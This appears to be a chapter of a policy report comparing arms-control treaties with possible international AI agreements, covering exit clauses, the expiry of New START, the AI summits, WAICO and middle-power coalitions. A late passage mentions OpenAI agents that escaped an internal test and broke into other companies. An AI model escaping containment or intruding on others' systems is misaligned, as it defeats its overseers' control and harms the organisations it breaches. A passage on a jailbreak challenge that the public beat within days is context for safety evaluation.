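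The ABM Treaty allowed withdrawal only if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised a party's "supreme interests". In its withdrawal note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited the end of the Soviet Union and the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Russia had not broken the treaty and had no way to challenge the American judgment. Six months later the United States was no longer bound by the treaty.

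Withdrawing from the ABM Treaty did the United States little harm at first. Russia abandoned START II the day after the withdrawal took effect, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002). START II would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it had never entered into force, and the two presidents had just signed another treaty reducing their arsenals. The greater harm may have come in 2018, when President Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, some designed to evade missile defences, as a response to the American withdrawal. He had other reasons to want them, so it is hard to say how many Russia would have built anyway.

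Thirty-one members of the House of Representatives sued to prevent President George W. Bush from withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, according to a reprint published by Yabloko, a Russian political party. A federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002. In practice, a president needs the votes of 67 senators to join a treaty but can withdraw without the approval of Congress.

The Iran deal of 2015 was even easier to abandon because President Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not address Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported. These were real gaps,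 but Obama had accepted them to get the nuclear limits, and the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to those limits. The United States then restored its sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that traded with Iran, so European governments that wanted to keep the deal could not deliver the benefits they had promised.

The INF Treaty is the clearest case of the United States leaving an agreement because another party breached it. It gave notice in February 2019 over Russia's alleged test of a banned missile, and NATO allies backed the American finding. Russia denied the accusation and claimed that American missile defence sites in Europe could launch banned missiles. The Trump administration also pointed out that China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles in the prohibited range. Staying would have bound the United States to limits that Russia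 was ignoring, so this withdrawal is much weaker evidence about American reliability than the withdrawal from the Iran deal.

The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, through several changes of party in the White House. The United States left the unratified Iran deal in less than three. Ratification probably helped the treaties last, but agreements that can win 67 Senate votes also start with broader support, so legal form alone doesn't explain the difference.

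### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to WSOC-TV's *Russia and US discussed nuclear arms and agreed talks need to start*.

Neither country withdrew. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which Presidents Biden and Putin had used in 2021, so the limits would end unless both governments decided to keep them. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

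The administration had serious reasons for wanting a different treaty. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it promised to respect the limits. Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, objected that the treaty left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has far more than the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio pointed to China, whose stockpile, by his figures, had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads. A treaty with Russia alone could leave the United States unable to respond to two growing rivals.

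These are better reasons to negotiate a new treaty than to ignore a one-year offer. Accepting the offer would have kept the limits in place during talks, though it would not have restored inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations for New START, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly add warheads to its missiles if the United States began to expand its deployed force. The counterargument is that another year would have rewarded Russia for keeping the limits while blocking the inspections.

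On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Such restraint needs no treaty, but without data exchanges and inspections each side has to rely on its own intelligence to check the other. China refused to join negotiations, arguing that the countries with much larger arsenals should reduce them first.

Talks on a successor had still not begun by late September, and the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin said their declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented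 summit*).

The American demand to include China in arms control talks points to a problem that an AI agreement would also face. A leading state may refuse limits with one rival because a third country is growing stronger, while that country refuses to join because it is still behind. This would be less of a problem at first for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because no third country is close to either of them, but the agreement would become harder to keep if one came close.

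### The disarmament promise

A leading state can also stay in an agreement but neglect its own obligations. Since the NPT took effect, many non-nuclear members have accused the nuclear powers of breaking their Article VI promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Court of Justice strengthened their case in 1996 with an advisory opinion that the duty includes concluding those negotiations.

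The United States can point to a stockpile that fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 3,748 in 2023, a reduction of 88 percent. American officials also argue that disarmament depends on conditions they don't control, including what Russia and China do. But most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from agreements with Moscow, and all five recognised nuclear powers are now modernising their weapons. New START's expiry also made it harder to argue that the United States and Russia are pursuing disarmament.

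NPT members meet every five years or so to review the treaty. Their conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The most immediate obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

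The American delegation said it was ready to accept the final draft, and it tried to save the part about improving future reviews. Russia, China and Iran blocked that part too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). It is therefore unfair to blame Washington alone for the failure.

On disarmament, however, Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists language that was removed or weakened, including passages on a successor to New START, no first use of nuclear weapons, and the urgency of disarmament. The drafters also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, although Biden and Xi had endorsed that principle in 2024.

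Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers it was wrong to assume that other states would keep their nonproliferation promises regardless of progress on disarmament. So far, nearly all of them have kept those promises. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and it did not leave because of slow disarmament. Resentment over slow disarmament has done more to prevent stricter rules than to drive states out of the treaty. Brazil, for example, said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would not accept additions to the NPT's obligations, such as the IAEA's stronger inspections, until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament.

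An AI agreement could produce the same complaint if it required most states to accept limits immediately but the leading state only to work towards them. To avoid this, the leader's duties would need dates and measurable terms, like everyone else's. For example, the United States might have to admit evaluators to its most advanced laboratories by a certain month, and other members' duties would start only after it had done so.

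### American positions on AI

The United States has supported some international statements on AI and refused others. In February 2023 the Biden administration presented a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The final version, in November, was not legally binding. It asked states to test military AI systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. It dropped the first version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

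The Trump administration changed course. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that about 60 countries, including China, endorsed. Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Britain objected instead that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

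In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a set of non-binding principles, but the United States and China did not. The American refusal was a larger change than its refusal in Paris, because the United States had led the 2023 declaration and endorsed the text on military AI from the 2024 summit in Seoul.

Trump has been more willing to propose international action under American leadership. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He didn't explain how it would work, and the convention still had no verification system in December 2026. AI could help analysts search scientific papers, trade records and national declarations for signs of weapons work. But it could not give inspectors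 access to a suspicious laboratory, and the United States rejected a plan for such access in 2001. Other governments would need a way to test the system before they trusted an accusation based on it.

Trump gave his fullest recent statement against global rules in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He called superintelligence the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and "almost completely good", though with "bad elements" that require careful management. He said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. His main reason was that the technology was bringing growth and prosperity to people all over the world.

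The administration has practical reasons for its position. An international body could slow American companies while China ignored its decisions, or could give China a say in how those companies work. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. Trump's position still leaves some room for agreements between governments. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to China's account of his talks with Xi, Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, though the account doesn't describe any specific safety mechanism.

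The proposals for American leadership require the United States to accept some rules itself, but its government changed its mind about even non-binding statements within three years. Other states therefore have reason to ask for a promise that the next president would find harder to reverse. Refusing to sign can still be more honest than signing and leaving later, and the declarations of 2023 to 2026 required so little that the American refusals had few direct effects.

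### Devices that bind a leader

No legal device can force a great power to keep a promise it is determined to break. The devices in the table can give it more to lose by leaving, or give other members time to respond.

| Device | How it helps | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | Starts with support from both parties | 34 senators can block it, and a president can leave alone | ABM Treaty, about 30 years |
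| Domestic law | Stays in force until Congress repeals it | A president may enforce it weakly | American limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer |
| Reciprocal steps | The rival can stop as soon as the leader does | Each side has to see what the other is doing | Withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 |
| Scheduled review | Members can repair the terms before anyone leaves | A few members can block every change | NPT review conferences |
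| Exit clause with notice | Others have time to prepare | The departing state judges its own reasons | ABM and INF treaties |

Domestic law is especially important for AI because private companies would have to do most of what the United States promised. An executive order is a poor substitute because the next president can revoke it. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Congress can also try to restrict a president's power to withdraw from an agreement. In December 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress, but it is uncertain whether courts would enforce that law.

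Reciprocal steps can work without a treaty or a law. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy many of them. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and both countries removed thousands of weapons from service. But there were no inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of not doing everything it had promised. For AI, reciprocal steps would work better for actions each side can observe, such as admitting evaluators, than for a halt to training.

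The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, may have bound the United States more effectively than any other agreement. No member has left it. The Senate approved it 83 to 0, and Congress wrote its limits into the Clean Air Act in 1990. Members review the science at least every four years and can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty.

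But American chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, so keeping the protocol did not mean giving up a market. AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable models. An AI agreement would therefore find it easier to copy the protocol's review procedure than to repeat its success. That procedure would let members adjust a computing limit as algorithms improved, without a Senate vote each time.

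### Exit clauses

A leading state wants a way out of an agreement in case it becomes dangerous or useless to it, and may refuse to join without one. An easy exit makes joining safer for the leader but gives everyone else less to rely on. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined how eight sets of agreements handle exit. None defined a point at which its purpose would be achieved and the whole agreement would end. They mostly set out how a single state could leave. The table gives examples, including the INF Treaty, which the paper did not examine.

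| Agreement | Notice | Must the state give a reason? | States that used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | No | Japan |
| NPT | Three months | Yes | North Korea, though many states dispute its withdrawal |
| ABM Treaty | Six months | Yes | United States |
| INF Treaty | Six months | Yes | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | Yes | None |
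| Paris Agreement on climate change | One year, after the first three years | No | United States, twice |
| Montreal Protocol | One year, after the first four years | No | None |

States have withdrawn from agreements that require a reason for leaving, and some agreements that require none have kept their members. The Biological Weapons Convention also shows that a state may prefer to cheat secretly rather than leave openly. A notice period is more useful than a list of permitted reasons because it gives the remaining members a fixed amount of time before the exit takes effect.

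How much notice the other states need depends on how quickly each side could resume large training runs. If the departing state needs *a* months to start one after its release from the agreement, and the others need *b* months, the notice period should last at least *b* − *a* months. If *a* is two and *b* is six, that is four months. But a state planning to leave could buy chips and prepare its data centres before giving notice, which would bring *a* close to zero. Inspectors would need to watch for such preparations as well as for forbidden training.

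Finke also recommends four months, but for a different reason. He assumes that NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing power used in any training run, and that an outsider then acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far was built in about four months, so members that could leave within that time should be able to stay ahead. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. An agreement between the United States and China nearly meets this condition, although neither would be likely to sign without a right to withdraw.

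### How an AI agreement could end

Finke proposes that the agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and the members would have to approve them. The conditions would cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

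Such conditions are hard to write because the easiest ones to check may not measure the danger. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get past a model's safeguards, and nobody obtained harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that accepted the first result as proof of safety would have relaxed its limit too soon. A council of experts could judge more accurately, but governments might not accept a council that could delay their companies.

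The agreement would end most safely if members raised the limit in steps. Suppose the limit starts at 10²⁶ operations per run, and after five years companies have enough chips for runs of 10²⁸. If developers also need only a third as many operations each year to get the same result, their methods will be 3⁵ = 243 times more efficient. Removing the limit would then allow a run equivalent to one that used the original methods and about 24,000 times as many operations as the original limit. Raising the limit tenfold at a time would let evaluators test the new models before the next increase. Research might slow under the limit, which would make the jump smaller, but the stock of chips could still grow.

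The more dangerous ending is a deadlock shortly before the deadline. Finke warns that companies that expected the limits to lapse would order chips and prepare their largest training runs in advance. Each government would see the other side preparing and have less reason to vote for an extension. The state most eager to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait. An agreement signed in 2027 would also reach its deadline under a different American president, who might feel no obligation to those who negotiated it.

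New START expired because its limits needed a new decision to continue. An AI agreement could instead extend its existing limit by six months whenever members failed to agree, and keep extending it until they did. Any state could still leave, but it would have to give notice and explain itself publicly rather than let the deadline pass. A state that wanted the limits to end would therefore gain less from a deadlock. Automatic extension would also make it harder to win the US Senate's approval, since Schlesinger's objection to a test ban without an end date helped defeat that treaty there in 1999.

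## Agreements built without a single leader

Governments that do not expect the United States to lead, or to stay in the agreements it joins, can try to write the rules themselves. Without the main military powers, groups of states have banned several kinds of weapon, including anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and nuclear weapons in 2017. Many states joined both treaties, but only the landmine ban changed what many armies did.

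### The landmine ban of 1997

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on them or comes close, often years after a war has ended. Governments first tried to restrict them through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 the members agreed on little more than making mines easier to detect and having some deactivate themselves.

That October, Canada held a meeting in Ottawa for governments that wanted a complete ban. Fifty came as full participants, along with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of private organisations. The Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by inviting the governments back to sign a treaty in December 1997. The invitation surprised even Canada's allies, but Austria already had a draft treaty.

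Canada and its partners made sure no reluctant state could block the treaty. To take full part in the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, a government had to endorse a declaration in favour of a ban. The rules also allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States joined late and asked for an exception for Korea, the right to delay compliance for nine years, and permission to keep the mines that protect its anti-tank mines. The others refused, and the conference adopted the treaty the day after the Americans gave up. In December, 122 states signed it, 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, compared with 35 months for the IAEA Statute. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

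Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and have destroyed more than 55 million. Over 50 countries once made such mines, but only about a dozen still do or keep the right to. Open trade in them has almost stopped, though the treaty is only partly responsible, because the United States had already banned exports in 1992 and other countries had done the same. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013.

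The ban also seems to have influenced some states outside it. The United States used hardly any anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, although it fought few wars in which they would have helped much. But Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. In late 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty and had promised not to accept them. Worldwide casualties that year were back above 6,000.

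In 2025, five countries bordering Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. If a member gives notice of withdrawal and is at war when the notice period ends, it stays bound until the war is over.

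About 160 states remain in the mine ban, so it has not collapsed, but it has lost the members with most reason to fear a non-member's army. Giving up mines made little difference to those states while they felt safe, and they left after a non-member showed near their borders how it would fight. An AI agreement without the United States and China could lose members in the same way if it required them to give up something important to their defence.

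### The nuclear-weapons ban of 2017

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons grew out of frustration with slow disarmament under the NPT. Its supporters, among them Austria, Mexico and South Africa, took the idea to the UN General Assembly, where the nuclear powers have no veto. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the text, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks. The United States, Britain and France said the same day that they did not intend to ever join. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and 74 states had joined by late 2025.

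A nuclear-armed state could join the treaty first and destroy its weapons afterwards, under a plan agreed with the other members. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit for destroying the weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and the treaty has not removed any warheads.

The treaty may have had some effect on what governments say. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes several nuclear powers, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's members had condemned nuclear threats in similar terms five months earlier. But Russia had been making such threats over Ukraine, and China and India had their own reasons to object, so the G20 might have used the word anyway.

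The two bans differ most in what their members had to give up. Many founders of the landmine ban had stocks of mines, and some, such as Italy, had been large producers. The members of the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons, and nearly all of them had already renounced them under the NPT.

Most governments have no frontier AI company to restrain, so a ban on superintelligence signed only by them would be much like the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. They would do better to start with something they control. For example, they could refuse to host large training runs that the developer had not reported.

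### The AI summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and invited China, a decision that the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described as prudent. Three more summits followed.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | An international scientific report; British and American testing institutes |
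| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Safety commitments by 16 companies; plans for a network of institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | A foundation for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Voluntary projects, mainly on access to AI |

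The company commitments made in Seoul came closest to a limit on laboratories. The companies, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. But each company chose its own level, several published late or not at all, and no government could penalise them.

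The summits gained more signatures as they moved away from safety. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, notes that Britain and the United States had renamed their safety institutes by 2025. Many who attended the Paris summit described it as a trade show for AI. The testing institutes have still been useful, as in the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3. A host country without the most advanced companies can help others find out how dangerous a model is if the developer publishes the model or hands it over.

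### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies and set out their duties in *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, no more than two from any one country, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. It reports each year on the evidence about non-military AI but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other interested groups together once a year. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

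The Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay and the United States voting against. The United States could not stop the appointments, but the Panel cannot require American companies to hand over data and depends on them for much of what it would need to know about unreleased models. The Dialogue produces a summary by its two chairs rather than commitments.

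These modest powers reflect what governments were willing to support. Chesterman, who worked for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that when states discussed an ambitious institution at a 2024 summit, there was "no appetite and even less money" for one. He also notes that fairly clear scientific agreement on climate change has not made action easy. The Panel could still settle some factual disputes, such as whether a proposed test measures a danger, before governments negotiate.

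*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) calls for a stronger governance system centred on the UN. It reports that documented AI incidents rose nearly twentyfold between 2019 and 2024, to more than 7,900, and argues that no country can deal with such risks alone. The increase probably reflects wider use of AI and more press coverage as well as greater danger. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published the report, with contributors from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Like the Chinese government, the report blames export controls for reducing the room for cooperation.

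### China's organisation

China has meanwhile founded its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

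WAICO had 38 founding members by mid-August. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists 37 in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Iran and Vietnam. No member of the G7 or the EU has joined. The members have about 40 percent of the world's population, rather than the nearly half given in a Chinese estimate that SESEC repeats, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of their combined population.

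China was the first country to ratify the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Many other signatories have yet to ratify it. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran used a first meeting in Beijing to ask for a department on AI ethics and for affordable access to computing power and models.

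Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, examined the powers the agreement creates in *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Each member has one vote in the organisation's council, which decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. If all 38 signatories join and vote, 26 of them could overrule China. But the agreement covers only civilian AI and leaves disputes to consultation. The organisation's only permanent bodies are the council and a secretariat, so it has no inspectors or standing group of scientists. The agreement also does not cap any one donor's share of the budget, which could give China influence beyond its single vote.

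WAICO's work will consist mainly of training, joint projects and matching countries that need AI with suppliers. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without formal authority over them. That is plausible, since officials who learn on Chinese systems may later adopt standards that suit those systems. WAICO would do little about dangerous models in China, because the arrangement does not oblige Chinese laboratories to admit inspectors.

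Many members join WAICO to keep their options open. The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* reports that Brazil is also considering an AI law modelled on the EU's. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states in the Chinese system could lose their place in the American one, but had not made this a rule. If it did, countries would have to choose a supplier before they could cooperate on safety.

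### Two powers acting together

The United States and China could limit the most advanced laboratories, which no other group of states can do. Neither would need to lead. American and Soviet cooperation on the NPT showed that two powers can cooperate without a single leader, and Snidal's argument that a few states can supply a public good applies most easily to two.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the two countries are already moving closer. Officials in both worry about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. Existing and draft rules in several countries, including China and the United States, single out models trained with around 10²⁶ operations. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two governments would set up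 a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

The commentary recommends building on this with common thresholds, tests before release and reports of serious incidents within about 72 hours. These are sensible places to start, but the two countries have not yet turned their similar worries into an agreement. The American order of June 2026 only invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, and it rejects compulsory licensing. Neither country would have to show the other its results.

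A two-power agreement would also need the cooperation of other countries, because developers elsewhere could build on open-weight models and data centres abroad could host training runs that both powers had forbidden at home. Those countries would have had no say in the rules, and many would suspect the two leaders of protecting their own position. Above all, the agreement would fail if relations between the two powers broke down, because nobody else could enforce it against either of them.

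### Many overlapping bodies

The Carnegie Endowment expected a "regime complex" to govern AI rather than a single institution. A regime complex is a set of overlapping bodies with different members, none of which has authority over the rest. Some would assess the science, and others would set standards, share benefits or deal with security. States could then cooperate on one problem while disagreeing about another, and could begin without a treaty.

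The Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026) reaches a similar view from an analysis of 714 policy documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. It recommends cooperating field by field rather than waiting for agreement on broad principles. This makes sense for hospital software or aviation, where regulators already know each other, but it is less useful for a general-purpose model, which may be used in every field and whose most serious dangers don't fall under any particular one.

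The Carnegie Endowment also warned that overlapping bodies can leave gaps, and that a dissatisfied state can move to a friendlier forum or create a new one. Expansión's *WAICO* (2026), a Mexican commentary, describes this risk in Pax Silica and WAICO. More countries may gain a voice, but shared standards on the safety of AI systems could become harder to agree on. Participation is also uneven. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that every G7 member belonged to all seven of the main AI initiatives, while a hundred states belonged to none.

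Overlapping bodies can produce binding law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, which is not a member, signed it that day but has not ratified it. The convention leaves national security to governments and mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use, and these exemptions cover much of what happens inside a frontier laboratory.

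The International Seabed Authority shows the risk of creating an international body without the state that has the technology. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that governments set up the Authority to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining before such mining was possible, but failed to bring in the United States. In April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters. The Authority objected but could not stop him.

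### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers are states, such as Canada, South Korea or Brazil, that have considerable wealth or influence but no realistic chance of dominating. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to act together. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between great powers and giant technology companies.

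A coalition without a single leader can best put pressure on companies by restricting access to its markets. A company will follow the coalition's rules if that costs it less than leaving would. To use invented numbers, a company that makes a profit of 30 in those countries will accept testing rules that cost it 12, but it will leave rather than accept a limit on development that would cost it 45 worldwide. Market rules also apply most naturally to products on sale. They are less suited to internal tests, such as the one that OpenAI agents escaped before breaking into other companies in July 2026.

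A few middle powers also have leverage that the members of the nuclear ban never had, because they control parts of the AI chip supply. Dutch and Japanese companies make essential chipmaking equipment, South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan makes the chips. Together they could slow every frontier laboratory, including the American ones. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that would restrict dangerous research, use trade measures against states that refused, and grow until even the superpowers had reason to join.

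This is the strongest version of the idea, but it places the greatest burden on the states least able to bear it. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts. The United States could retaliate long before a shortage of chips slowed its laboratories, which already have large stocks. The supplying states might accept such risks after a disaster, but are very unlikely to accept them based on a forecast of one.

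The coalition could do useful work before then. Chesterman observes that major changes in international institutions have usually needed a crisis, though the Montreal Protocol may be an exception. Middle powers could write a treaty text, agree on what counts as an incident, and test monitoring devices in their own data centres, where no superpower would have to expose its secrets. Canada could set its 14-month deadline in 1996 partly because Austria had already drafted a treaty text.
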